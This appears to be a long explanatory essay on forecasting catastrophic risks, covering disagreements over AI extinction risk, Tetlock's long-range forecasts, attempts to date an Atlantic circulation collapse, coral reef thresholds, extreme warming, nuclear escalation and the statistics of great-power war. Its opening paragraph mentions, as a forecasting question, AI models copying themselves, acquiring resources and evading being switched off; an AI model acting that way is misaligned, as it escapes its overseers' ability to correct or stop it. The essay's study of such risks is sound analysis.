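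The researchers hoped to find a "crux", a question whose answer would bring the two sides together, so they asked participants how they would revise their estimates after each possible answer. The best short-term question could be expected to close only about one percentage point of a gap of about 25. The most important crux for the worried group was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude by 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off. A yes would raise the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to 1%. But the sceptics gave a yes only about a 1% chance, so on average they expected their estimate to move by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

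Karger's case against the first hypothesis is convincing for this project but less so for the tournament, where participants divided their attention between AI and dozens of other subjects. The project also chose people from opposite ends of the debate, who may be harder to persuade than most. When the institute went back to a few of the original participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most kept their forecasts despite the new evidence.

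### Forecasts over decades

Little is known about how well people forecast over decades. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* observes that most arguments rely on anecdotes: optimists list old predictions that came true, and pessimists list ones that failed. A proper experiment takes at least ten years to produce a result, and many historical forecasts are too vague to score.

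The best evidence comes from *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who later worked on the 2022 tournament, collected forecasts from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries would openly declare itself a nuclear power, and back the claim with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible border changes and secessions. The last forecasts came due in 2022.

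Tetlock and colleagues mainly used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The average scores for the 25-year forecasts were:

| Forecaster or rule | Nuclear proliferation | Border change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predict no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |
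| Predict the average rate of change | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Non-experts | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Experts in the subject | 0.05 | 0.15 |

People beat both rules here, even though the average-rate rule used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Enough countries acquired weapons or lost territory over the 25 years that always predicting "no change" did badly. Expertise helped with proliferation but not with borders. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), a reply to commentators, reports that proliferation experts gave average forecasts of 71% to 75% for India, Pakistan and North Korea, all of which went on to test weapons, while non-experts gave 51% to 54%. The experts were still far from perfect, since they also gave Iran 52%.

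One of the commentators, Daniel Treisman, attributed the difference between the two subjects to how regular their causes are. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a bomb, and specialists can check for them, whereas borders change for many unrelated local reasons. On this view, experts are most useful where events follow regular causes that outsiders tend to miss. AI catastrophe is a hard case by that standard, because none has happened and researchers disagree about which steps would lead to one.

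The study is small, and its proliferation result rests on 15 experts and three countries that changed status. Participants spent only about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a better chance of being right. Answers had to be multiples of 10%, and 65% of them were zero. On that scale, both the experts' 3% for extinction from AI and the superforecasters' 0.38% would round to zero, so the study cannot show whether anyone can tell risks of that size apart.

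The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Proliferation experts gave 5% for the first ten years and 11% for 25 years, while the others gave 13% and 18%. Nobody used one by 2022, so the experts scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the experts would have scored worse because of their low estimates, at 0.85 against 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that we cannot tell from a single run of history whether the true risk was tiny or people were lucky. Even if the risk had been 5% every year, there would have been a 28% chance of getting through 25 years without a war. For the century to 2097, the experts gave 40% and the others 42%, so knowing which group had been more accurate would hardly change the forecast.

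### The questions that resolve in 2030

The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. The climate questions cover global temperature, the cost of green hydrogen, carbon capture, and the share of electricity from wind and solar. The AI questions include American spending on computing research, labor force participation in rich countries, and whether Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. Other questions ask about nuclear attacks with significant casualties and international health emergencies that kill at least 10,000 people.

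Few of these can separate the two groups. Both expected about two such health emergencies, for example, and *The Extinction Tournament* reports little or no difference in their forecasts for three AI benchmarks in 2030. The AGI question is more promising, since the experts gave it 9% and the superforecasters 1%. A yes would be nine times as probable on the experts' forecast as on the superforecasters', but a no would favour the superforecasters only slightly, since the forecasts put it at 91% and 99%.

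The Forecasting Research Institute also plans to check whether people who forecast well over two or three years still do so over eight, and whether the best eight-year forecasters have distinctive views about extinction. If short-run skill fades by 2030, it will be an even poorer guide to accuracy about 2100. The best forecasters' views will deserve more weight if their skill lasts, although nobody will have a track record with the kinds of events in the AI and nuclear questions that matter most.

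## What tips in the climate, and can it be dated?

Forecasts about AI and nuclear war rest largely on judgement. Climate scientists have physical laws, long temperature records and computer models, so a climate tipping point seems easier to date. They have tried hardest to date the collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), the system of currents that carries warm water north through the Atlantic. Two researchers published an estimated date in 2023, and other groups have since found faults in their calculation.

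### How the Atlantic circulation could tip

Warm, salty water flows north near the surface, cools in the far North Atlantic, becomes dense enough to sink, and returns south thousands of metres down. Keating's Carbon Brief explainer, *Is global warming tipping key Atlantic ocean currents towards 'collapse'?*, puts the average flow at about 17 sverdrups (17 million cubic metres of water per second) at the RAPID array, a line of moored instruments that has measured the flow since 2004.

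Global warming makes the northern water warmer and, through extra rain and melting ice, less salty. Both changes make it lighter, so less of it sinks and the circulation slows. A slower circulation brings less salt from the tropics, which leaves the northern water fresher still. This salt feedback could make the slowdown self-sustaining.

In 1961 the oceanographer Henry Stommel used a simple model to show that such a circulation can have two stable states. A strong flow sustains itself by importing salt, while a weak flow stays weak because it imports little. If enough fresh water pushes the circulation into the weak state, removing that water may not restore the strong flow, as with the lake that stays green. It is less certain whether the real AMOC behaves this way today. In one set of experiments that Keating describes, modellers added fresh water to the North Atlantic in eight climate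 models and then stopped. The circulation recovered in four models and stayed weak in the other four.

The loss of the strong state has a standard mathematical description, the fold. Without its constants, the equation is:

dx/dt = λ − x²

Here x is the strength of the circulation, measured from the level at which the strong state disappears, and dx/dt is how fast that strength changes. The driver λ works like a safety margin that shrinks as the northern water gets lighter.

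The circulation is steady when x² equals λ, which happens at x = √λ and x = −√λ. The upper state is stable. If x rises slightly above √λ, then x² exceeds λ and x falls back, and if x drops slightly below √λ, it rises again. The lower state is unstable, so any small change from −√λ grows, and a push that takes the circulation below that point sends it into decline. As λ shrinks, the two states move closer together until they meet at λ = 0 and disappear. Once λ is negative, dx/dt is negative for every x, so the circulation weakens however strong it was.

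The same equation explains why recovery slows near the threshold, an effect researchers call critical slowing down. Suppose a stormy winter moves the circulation a small distance u away from its stable state. Substituting x = √λ + u into the equation gives du/dt = −2√λ·u − u². When u is small, the u² term is negligible, so the disturbance fades at a rate of 2√λ. This rate is 4 at λ = 4 but only 0.2 at λ = 0.01, so the same disturbance takes twenty times as long to fade.

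Nobody can stop the weather and time one recovery, but slow recovery leaves traces in ordinary data. Disturbances pile up before earlier ones have faded, so the circulation wanders further from its average and its variance rises. Each month also looks more like the month before, which raises the autocorrelation, the correlation between successive readings. If σ measures the strength of the random disturbances, then near the stable state:

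variance = σ² / (4√λ)

autocorrelation = e^(−2√λ·Δt)

where Δt is the time between readings. Between λ = 4 and λ = 0.01, the variance grows twentyfold. Random disturbances can also tip the system early, before λ reaches zero, because the distance from the stable state to the unstable one is only 2√λ.

### From a warning to a date

Rising variance suggests that a system is losing stability. In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) also estimated when the circulation would become unstable.

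The record of direct AMOC measurements was far too short for this, so they used sea-surface temperatures since 1870 in the subpolar gyre as a stand-in, or "fingerprint". This region of the North Atlantic cools when the AMOC brings less heat. They subtracted twice the global average change to remove the effect of global warming. The variance and autocorrelation of what remained rose above their earlier range around 1970.

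They then used the variance formula to estimate λ from the variance in each stretch of the record. They assumed that λ was constant at first and then moved towards zero in a straight line. The best fit put the start of that decline in 1924, and extending the line to zero gave 2057. A second method fitted the fold equation to all the monthly data at once and gave 2065, with a 95% confidence interval of 2037 to 2109.

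This date is when the currents would pass the tipping point, and they would still be flowing then. Stefan Rahmstorf of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research said in an institute press release that the currents in climate models take 50 to 100 years to shut down fully after passing the tipping point. On those figures, a crossing in 2065 would mean a shutdown between 2115 and 2165. Keating notes that scientists use "collapse" for both events, which makes headlines about a collapse by mid-century easy to misread.

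The interval in the first published version was 2025 to 2095. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen reported in an archive of updated code, *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023* (2024), that an error had shifted the tipping date by eight years. The journal published a correction in August 2025.

### What happens when the assumptions change

Two overlapping teams have repeated the calculation under other assumptions: Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, and Morr, Ben-Yami and colleagues (2026) in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time*. Neither team disputes that the AMOC might tip.

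The most basic problem is that the fold equation has a tipping point built in, so fitting it to data can show when the system would tip but not whether it would. Morr and colleagues replaced it with an equation that includes an x³ term and can describe either a true tipping point or a smooth, reversible decline. The new equation fitted the temperature record at least as well, and the best fit had no tipping point. They then used it to generate 1,000 artificial records that resembled the real one but came from a system that would never tip. When they applied the original method to these records, it still placed the collapse around the middle of this century.

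Ben-Yami and colleagues ran a similar test with an even simpler system that had no threshold, and the original method still produced a finite tipping date every time.

The method also assumes that the driver will keep changing at a constant rate. In the historical record, the logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration comes closest to doing so. Ben-Yami and colleagues point out that this would continue only on the most extreme of the standard emissions pathways, with no climate policy and a fast-growing fossil-fuel economy. Because the calculation fixes the date from past data, it can't account for how emissions cuts might change that date.

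Even if the fold equation is right, the interval of 2037 to 2109 is too narrow. A procedure for 95% intervals should capture the true value at least 95% of the time. Morr and colleagues tested the procedure behind this interval on artificial data with known tipping dates. Under one set of conditions, with a true date of 3924, the intervals almost never contained that date. The failure was milder in less extreme cases, but when the true date was 2174, about 15% of the intervals were still at least as early as the published one. The procedure seemed to work much better near the values that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen estimated, but nobody knows whether the real AMOC has those values.

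The interval is narrow largely because the fitting procedure penalizes small values of one of the equation's constants. Without the penalty, the interval widened to 2042 to 2834, and with improved code it widened further, to 2042 to 5108. Morr and colleagues also tried a Bayesian version, which starts from broad assumptions about the constants and updates them with the data. It gave a median of 2122 and a 95% range of 2055 to 2512.

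The estimated date also depends on the fingerprint. Earlier researchers subtracted the global average temperature once, but Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen subtracted it twice because high northern latitudes warm faster than the world average. Morr and colleagues found, however, that the Pacific at similar latitudes has warmed at about the same rate as the global ocean. They also found mistakes in how the 2023 paper averaged the temperatures. After they corrected these, the fingerprint no longer showed a significant rise in variance and autocorrelation. Another common fingerprint, which compares temperatures in the North and South Atlantic, gave dates centuries or millennia away. The subpolar gyre may also have its own tipping point, so a warning from its temperatures might not be about the AMOC.

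Finally, the temperature record is uneven. Few ships took measurements in the 19th century, and the data set that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used fills the gaps with a method that pulls unmeasured areas towards the average. This damps the early ups and downs, so part of the later rise in variance comes from better coverage of the ocean as more ships reported. When Ben-Yami and colleagues applied Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's dating method to a data set that fills gaps differently, they got a tipping date after the year 3000.

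| Calculation | Estimated tipping date |
| --- | --- |
| Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, first version | 2057 (2025–2095) |
| Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, corrected | 2065 (2037–2109) |
| The same, subtracting the global average once | 2123 (2075–2288) |
| Morr and colleagues, Bayesian version | 2122 (2055–2512) |
| Morr and colleagues, no penalty, original code | 2042–2834 |
| Morr and colleagues, no penalty, improved code | 2042–5108 |
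| Morr and colleagues, equation with a term in x³ | No tipping |
| Ben-Yami and colleagues, other temperature data | After 3000 |
| Ben-Yami and colleagues, other data and fingerprints | As late as after 4700 |
| Ben-Yami and colleagues, including measurement uncertainty | 2050 to never |

The recalculated ranges mostly begin around the middle of this century, close to where the original one does, but extend far into the future. The critics have therefore shown that one cannot tell from these data whether a tipping point would come around 2050, in 2500 or never, but they have not ruled out the 2050 date.

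Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen anticipated some of this. They argued that the fold equation fits several ocean and climate models surprisingly well, even far from the threshold. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (2025) contradicts this, finding in simulated collapses that, for many measurements, the equation becomes a fair description only extremely close to the threshold. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen also tried subtracting the global average once and three times, and they accepted that the true uncertainty would be larger if their equation were wrong. Their later corrections changed the code but not the method.

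The evidence that the AMOC has become less stable is better than the evidence for any tipping date. The way researchers fill gaps in the data affects autocorrelation and recovery rates less than it affects variance, and Ben-Yami and colleagues report that several fingerprints still show slower recovery after allowing for errors in the data. Niklas Boers, a co-author of both critical papers, told Keating that the AMOC has moved closer to a possible tipping point but that nobody can say when it might reach one. The claim that it has moved closer is itself an inference, because recovery can also slow in systems that have no threshold.

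A longer record than RAPID's 22 years would help, but collecting it might take centuries. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, simulated a collapse in a climate model and found warning signals up to 250 years beforehand, after about 550 years of monitoring.

The estimated date also depends on what is measured. *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024) tests dating methods on a simulated collapse in model year 1758. Salinity in some parts of the South Atlantic gave roughly the right date, but temperature gave 1959, two centuries late. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (2024), van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra proposed monitoring how much fresh water the AMOC carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic. They concluded that the present AMOC is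 heading towards tipping, but this indicator has not produced a date from real-world data either.

### How far the models expect it to weaken

Climate models calculate how the ocean responds to a given path of emissions, so they don't rely on a long extrapolation from a single temperature record. They consistently project that the AMOC will weaken this century, but differ on how much. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has medium confidence that the AMOC will not collapse abruptly before 2100. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* notes that earlier assessments had high confidence.

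Giving more weight to models that match the present ocean can narrow the range. Two recent attempts reached different answers. In April 2026 Portmann and colleagues compared models with observations of the AMOC and of temperature and salinity in several regions. The climate scientist David Armstrong McKay explains their results in *Is the AMOC closer to collapse than thought?* (climatetippingpoints.info, 2026). On an intermediate emissions path, the models project an AMOC weakening of 32 ± 37% by 2100 without the observations and 51 ± 8% with them. On a low-emissions path, the projected weakening is about 20 ± 25%.

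Bonan, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *Observational constraints imply limited future Atlantic meridional overturning circulation weakening*, estimated that this circulation (the AMOC) will weaken by 18 to 43% by the end of the century, whatever the emissions path. They based this on a physical relationship: the AMOC's strength is proportional to the north–south difference in water density multiplied by the square of the circulation's depth. If the density difference stays the same, a circulation that becomes 10% shallower loses about 19% of its strength. Models with a strong, deep AMOC today tend to lose the most, because surface warming and fresh water reach further down in them. Bonan and colleagues concluded that the models with the largest declines misrepresent the layering of the present ocean.

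The two ranges barely touch, at 43%. Portmann and colleagues tested their method by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its future from the others, and it had smaller errors than the alternatives. This counts in its favour, but shows only that the method predicts models well. If the models all leave out the same process, the test cannot reveal the omission, and the standard projections do leave out the growing flow of meltwater from Greenland. Bonan and colleagues have a clearer physical explanation, though their relationship accounts for only about three quarters of the differences between models. An uncertainty of ±8% looks too small when another careful study's range falls almost entirely outside it.

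Most simulations stop in 2100, before a slow shutdown would finish. In *Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse* (2025), Drijfhout, Angevaare and colleagues examined the few that modellers had continued to 2300 or 2500. The circulation shut down in all nine models on the high-emissions path and in two of nine on the low path. In every extended run where it had weakened to below about 10 sverdrups by 2100, it later shut down, so they applied that threshold to the models that stop in 2100. Combining both groups, they estimated an eventual shutdown in 25% of models on the low path, 37% on the intermediate path and 70% on the high path. The paper's closing paragraph originally gave different numbers, which Drijfhout's *Corrigendum* (2025) corrected.

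The 37% has the weakest support because only two models had extended runs on the intermediate path. In one of them, the modellers ran the same simulation 14 times with slightly different starting conditions, and the circulation shut down in two of the runs. The physics and emissions were the same each time, so chance decided the outcome. Also, a shutdown in a quarter of models does not mean a 25% probability for the real ocean, because the models share many of their flaws.

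These simulations also show how hard it is to date a threshold. In one model, the AMOC shut down on both the low and the high path. Drijfhout and colleagues infer that it may have passed its tipping point before 2050, possibly as early as the start of this century. Even with the complete history of the simulated ocean, including its future, they could not narrow the crossing to less than about fifty years.

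Other modellers are more optimistic. *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes* (2025) reports that the AMOC weakened but did not collapse in any of the experiments it covers, even with extreme greenhouse gas levels or large amounts of added fresh water. Keating explains that winds over the Southern Ocean sustained some overturning. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a collapse, since the circulation can keep moving some water while carrying too little heat north to warm Europe.

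### How 51% became a coin toss

In April 2026, news outlets confused the amount by which the AMOC was projected to weaken with the probability that it would shut down. Portmann and colleagues had projected that the AMOC would lose 51% of its strength by 2100. Rahmstorf, commenting on the study, told the Guardian that the chance of a shutdown was more than 50%. Channel 4 News then told viewers that scientists put the chance of a "catastrophic slowdown" by the end of the century at over 50%, and the Independent described collapse as "almost inevitable".

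Armstrong McKay traces Rahmstorf's estimate to a separate judgement, based partly on work by Drijfhout and colleagues, who found a shutdown in 37% of models on the intermediate emissions path and 70% on the high one. A figure above 50% makes sense if emissions end up between those paths, or if models make the AMOC too stable, as many researchers suspect. But that figure covers shutdowns after 2100. Portmann and colleagues project a weakening of 43% to 59%, well short of the 80% that usually counts as a collapse, and their projection doesn't show whether the decline would be reversible.

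### Coral reefs and thresholds in degrees

A threshold stated as a temperature needs fewer assumptions than a date, because it does not depend on how fast the world warms. Warm-water corals are the best-known recent example. They get most of their food from algae in their tissue. When the water stays too hot for weeks, they expel the algae and turn white, and many starve. A reef can recover from one bleaching in a decade or so, but if heatwaves come more often than that, seaweed can take over and keep new corals from settling.

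*Earth System Tipping Point Risks*, part of the Global Tipping Points report that an international group of scientists published in October 2025, puts the central estimate for coral reefs' tipping point at 1.2°C of global warming. The world has already warmed by about 1.4°C, and the worst coral bleaching on record took place between 2023 and 2025. Many newspapers reported that the planet had crossed its first climate tipping point.

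Peter Mumby, an ecologist at the University of Queensland, accepted that reefs were in decline but told reporters that corals might adapt and that some reefs could remain viable even at 2°C. A single global figure also averages over thousands of reefs, which have different species and local conditions and may each have their own threshold. If reefs do share one threshold, passing the central estimate means they have more likely than not crossed it. The IPCC had earlier projected that 70 to 90% of reefs would be lost at 1.5°C and more than 99% at 2°C. Losses on that scale would be a disaster for the people who depend on reefs for food and storm protection, whether or not there is a tipping point.

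Temperature thresholds for other systems are less settled. Global Tipping Points puts the AMOC's at around 2°C. Keating describes a 2025 study involving René van Westen that puts it at around 2.5°C, and a 2022 estimate was 4°C. The time available to react also differs between systems. A reef can die in one hot summer, while an ice sheet can survive a temporary overshoot of its threshold if temperatures fall soon enough.

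### Is any of this existential?

The collapse of the AMOC could cause a global catastrophe without threatening extinction. Keating cites simulations in which cold extremes approach −20°C in London and −48°C in Oslo despite global warming. Arable farming could largely end in Britain, and the monsoons could shift in regions where more than half the world's people live. Global Tipping Points finds that 45% of the links it assessed between tipping systems involve the AMOC, so its failure could help to destabilise the Amazon rainforest or the West Antarctic ice sheet. But the collapse would take decades or a century, and large parts of the world would remain habitable.

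A more direct threat would come from extreme warming, and here the key quantity is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Each doubling adds about the same amount, so if S is the sensitivity and C is the concentration in parts per million, the long-run warming from carbon dioxide is roughly:

warming = S × log₂(C / 280)

where 280 is the concentration before industrialisation. The IPCC's best estimate of S is 3°C. A concentration of 1,120, four times the pre-industrial level, is about what the highest standard emissions pathway reaches in 2100.

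| Climate sensitivity | Warming at 560 ppm | Warming at 700 ppm | Warming at 1,120 ppm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5°C | 2.5°C | 3.3°C | 5.0°C |
| 3°C | 3.0°C | 4.0°C | 6.0°C |
| 4°C | 4.0°C | 5.3°C | 8.0°C |
| 5°C | 5.0°C | 6.6°C | 10.0°C |

Warming of 10°C would require both very high emissions and high climate sensitivity. If there were a 1 in 50 chance of quadrupled carbon dioxide, and the IPCC's 5% chance of a sensitivity above 5°C were independent of it, the chance of both would be 1 in 1,000. But the two are not really independent, because warming thaws frozen ground and dries out forests, which releases more carbon. If sensitivity is high, the same human emissions would therefore tend to lead to a higher concentration of carbon dioxide. Some analysts think even the warming in the middle of this table is unlikely, and RAND puts the chance of more than 4°C at under 1%.

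High latitudes would stay liveable even at such temperatures. People cool themselves by sweating, which fails when the air is too hot and humid. Sherwood and Huber calculated in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress* (2010) that fatal combinations of heat and humidity would begin in some places at about 7°C of warming and spread to the regions where most people now live at 11 or 12°C. Later experiments on volunteers found that the body's limit is lower than they assumed, so the danger begins at less warming. In *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2022), the researcher John Halstead built several models of the direct risk of extinction from climate change and struggled to get the figure above 1 in 100,000.

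Luke Kemp, who objects to studying hazards one at a time, also thinks direct extinction is too narrow a test. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues argued that researchers have neglected the worst cases. They cited counts of temperatures mentioned in IPCC reports, which showed that warming of 3°C or more got less attention than its likelihood deserved. They gave four reasons to take a climate catastrophe seriously. Climate change has played a part in past mass extinctions and in the fall of some societies. It could set off other disasters, such as wars or epidemics. Food shortages, economic losses and lost land could combine until many systems failed together. Climate change could also leave humanity too weak to recover from another disaster, such as nuclear war. They proposed research on each of these, including how heat might affect unstable countries with nuclear weapons.

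Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie replied later that year in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*. They argued that scientists had, if anything, studied extreme futures too much, because thousands of papers used the highest emissions pathway long after it had become implausible. Kemp and colleagues answered that lower emissions do not rule out extreme warming, since the climate may be more sensitive than expected.

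The two groups were partly talking about different bodies of research. Studies that run the highest emissions pathway through a crop model do cover an extreme future, as Burgess and colleagues say. But they rarely examine what governments would do after several failed harvests in a row, which is what Kemp and colleagues want to know. The critics are right that the highest pathway has become a poor guide to what will happen, but there is still a gap in research on famine and political collapse.

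Halstead's figure does not settle the matter either, because it covers only direct extinction, and most of the case in *Climate Endgame*, by Kemp and colleagues, is about indirect harm. The paper proposes a research programme but gives no probability. Someone who believes that societies usually adapt and rebuild can accept all of its climate science and still put the existential risk very low. A famine that killed a billion people would be existential only if the survivors never recovered, and neither climate models nor the record of past warm periods provides much evidence about whether they would recover.

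## What counts as a tipping point for great-power war?

Great-power war has no measurable quantity equivalent to the ocean current that oceanographers fear might tip. Arsenals and military budgets grew before some past wars, but they also grew for much of the Cold War, and nobody knows of a level at which fighting must begin. Wars start with decisions, accidents and misread signals, usually in a crisis that could have ended differently. Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025), in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, describe how American officials split during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Hawks wanted whatever was most likely to remove the Soviet missiles, even at a small risk of disaster, while doves wanted whatever made nuclear war least likely. The outcome depended partly on which group the president listened to.

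The idea of a tipping point fits better once a crisis is under way. If one side puts its nuclear forces on alert, the other may fear an attack and do the same, which seems to confirm the first side's fears. The danger then feeds itself, like the algae in the lake, and may keep growing after the original quarrel has stopped mattering. The comparison is limited, though, because leaders can negotiate to stop the escalation.

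### Three places a war could tip

One possible tipping point is the outbreak of direct fighting. Deaths create pressure to retaliate, leaders who back down lose standing, and allies may have promised to join in. But nuclear-armed states have fought each other and stopped. The Soviet Union and China clashed on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought a small war in 1999.

A second candidate is the first use of a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. It would end the record of non-use for good, and other governments would have to plan for a world in which nuclear attacks happen.

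The third is the moment after which nobody can stop the escalation, which is what "commitment" means for ice sheets and lakes. It might come when leaders lose contact with their own forces, or when one side becomes convinced that it must fire its missiles or lose them. No instrument would detect it, and people at the time might disagree about whether it had passed.

In 2024, Kwong and colleagues held three workshops to find out how specialists see these steps. The workshops covered conflicts between the United States and each of North Korea, Russia and China, and the 36 participants included nuclear experts, country specialists and skilled forecasters. Each group received four imaginary crises set in 2029, all of which began with 25 deaths. Participants then estimated the chance of the crises escalating through five further steps: another 100 deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear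 use by the adversary in the region, nuclear use by the United States, and a nuclear attack on an American state.

In one of the China crises, participants' estimates of the chance of reaching the top step differed by a factor of 100 billion billion. Part of this gap comes from multiplying the chances of each step. Five steps at 10% each give 1 in 100,000 for the whole ladder, while five at 1% give 1 in 10 billion. Participants also disagreed about the order of the steps. Each tended to think one route up the ladder much likelier than the others, but for every crisis the group named at least five different routes. Their answers also implied that if an adversary alerted its nuclear forces, there was a 40 to 45% chance it would do so before the fighting had killed another 100 people, so the first two steps may well come in reverse.

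Most forecasters did not treat first use as a point of no return. In about two-thirds of answers, a nuclear war was most likely to stop after the adversary's first use, less likely to stop after an American reply, and least likely to reach the American homeland. Suppose each stage has a 40% chance of leading to the next. Then 60% of nuclear wars stop at the first stage, 24% stop at the second, and 16% reach the American homeland. So even a forecaster whom Kwong and colleagues would class as an optimist could expect nearly one nuclear war in six to become all-out.

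The definition of nuclear use may also partly explain the optimism, because it included a test or demonstration in a remote place outside the country's own territory. Participants thought a conflict was most likely to turn nuclear this way, and they did not expect the United States to respond with a nuclear weapon. A strike on a city or an army would be harder to contain.

Policymakers act on such estimates anyway. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, whom Kwong and colleagues cite, American intelligence agencies judged in late 2022 that there was a 50% chance Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson. The Russians withdrew before they were encircled, so the estimate was never tested.

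### How often wars start and how large they grow

Individual crises are hard to judge, but the long record of past wars might at least give an average. In the 1940s, the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson proposed that new wars begin at random, with the same chance every year, and that their sizes follow a power law. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested both rules on the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 and killed at least 1,000 people in battle. The chapter presents results Clauset first published in 2018.

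The starting dates fitted the first rule. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, but the gaps ranged from nothing to 18 years, as one would expect if each year's chance were the same whatever had happened the year before. For wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, the sizes fitted the second:

P(a war kills at least x people) ∝ x^−0.53

Under this rule, a war ten times as deadly is about 30% as likely (10^−0.53 ≈ 0.30). Most everyday quantities don't follow this pattern. To show the difference, Clauset imagines a United States where heights have the same average as now but follow a power law. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring people at random would see a long run of tiny ones and might wrongly conclude that giants no longer existed.

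The relative peace since the Second World War could be luck. Clauset defined large wars as the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Ten began between 1914 and 1939, or one every 2.7 years, and five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. Clauset simulated many histories in which the risk never changed, and 62% of them contained a stretch at least as long and peaceful as the post-war one. If large wars continued at the slower post-war rate, it would take about another hundred years to rule out luck by the usual statistical standard. If the risk is constant, the chance of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War is 43% per century.

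Wars result from human decisions, yet their pattern resembles a series of dice rolls. In a summary from the University of Colorado Boulder (2018), Clauset argues that people shape particular wars, but the international system is too large and changeable for anyone to have much effect on the long-run pattern. He also calls it a mystery that the pattern has held while population, trade and weapons have changed so much. One possibility is that war became rarer among European powers and more common elsewhere, and the two trends happened to cancel out.

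This does not show that the risk of war has stayed the same, because a test that needs another century to detect a real improvement provides little evidence about whether one has happened. Clauset also counts large wars between any states, such as Iran and Iraq in the 1980s, so his result is only indirectly about great powers.

Another weakness of the data is that, for years before 1920, the standard data set counts a country as a state only if it had at least 500,000 people and senior diplomatic ties with Britain and France. That left 23 states in 1816, nearly all of them European, whereas a data set with looser rules includes 135. The early figures therefore cover Europe in an unusually calm period just after the Napoleonic Wars, while the later ones cover the whole world. If the early data covered more of the world, or started twenty years sooner, they might show that war has declined.

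### What 80 peaceful years are worth as evidence

Great powers have not fought one another on the scale of a world war since 1945, and historians call this period the long peace. Some would start it in 1953, because American and Chinese troops fought each other in the Korean War, though China's standing as a great power was then debatable. The formula for hazard rates gives the probability of 80 years without such a war at different levels of risk.

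| Yearly risk of a great-power war | Chance of 80 years without one |
| --- | --- |
| 2% | 20% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 0.5% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 92% |

Suppose one historian puts the risk of great-power war at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.5%. The chance of 80 years of peace is about 45% at the first rate and 67% at the second, a ratio of about 1.5 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. Someone who started out thinking the two rates equally likely should now be about 60% confident in the lower one. A ratio of 10 to 1 would take around 460 years of peace. The 80-year record is stronger evidence against higher rates, favouring 0.5% over 2% by about 3.4 to 1.

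The political scientist Bear Braumoeller argued in *Only the Dead* (2019) that the long peace did not prove great-power war had become less likely. Great powers had previously fought about two wars a century, which implies a roughly 2% chance of war each year. At that rate, there was a 21% chance of 77 years without one. Braumoeller also measured how often pairs of countries with some reason to fight exchanged fire. By this measure, the Cold War was the most violent period since 1800 apart from the world wars, and the rate dropped only around the end of the 20th century.

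Stephen Clare, who researches great-power conflict, combined this argument with the opposite one. Under one hypothesis, the risk stayed at 2% a year; under the other, it fell by 80% after 1945, to 0.4%. Clare gave the first a 65% chance before taking the long peace into account. Seventy-seven years of peace had a 21% chance under the first hypothesis and a 73% chance under the second, so his estimates became 35% for constant risk and 65% for a lasting decline. Weighting the two forecasts by these probabilities gave a 45% chance of a great-power war in the next 77 years. Starting from 80% or 40% instead of 65% moved that result only to 55% or 35%, respectively.

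That stability is a little misleading, because Clare varied the weight on each hypothesis but not the 80% fall, which was a guess. Several things could explain a fall of some size. Nuclear weapons make a war between their owners far more destructive, and scholars of war largely agree that they make one less likely. Trade probably helps too, though according to one well-known study, the growth of trade between the United States and China cut the risk of conflict by only 27%, and world trade was at a record high just before 1914. Democracies seldom fight each other, but this can't explain peace with the Soviet Union. Five forecasters from the group Samotsvety put the chance of a great-power war this century at 23.5%, about half Clare's figure.

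### Can past wars tell us about extinction?

Clare then estimated the chance of a war that killed everybody. If a power law holds for wars of any size, Braumoeller's figures give each new war about a 3 in 10,000 chance of causing eight billion battle deaths. Clare doubled this to allow for civilians. Assuming that a war starts every two years, but that wars are less frequent and less severe if war is in lasting decline, Clare put the chance of extinction by 2100 at about 1%.

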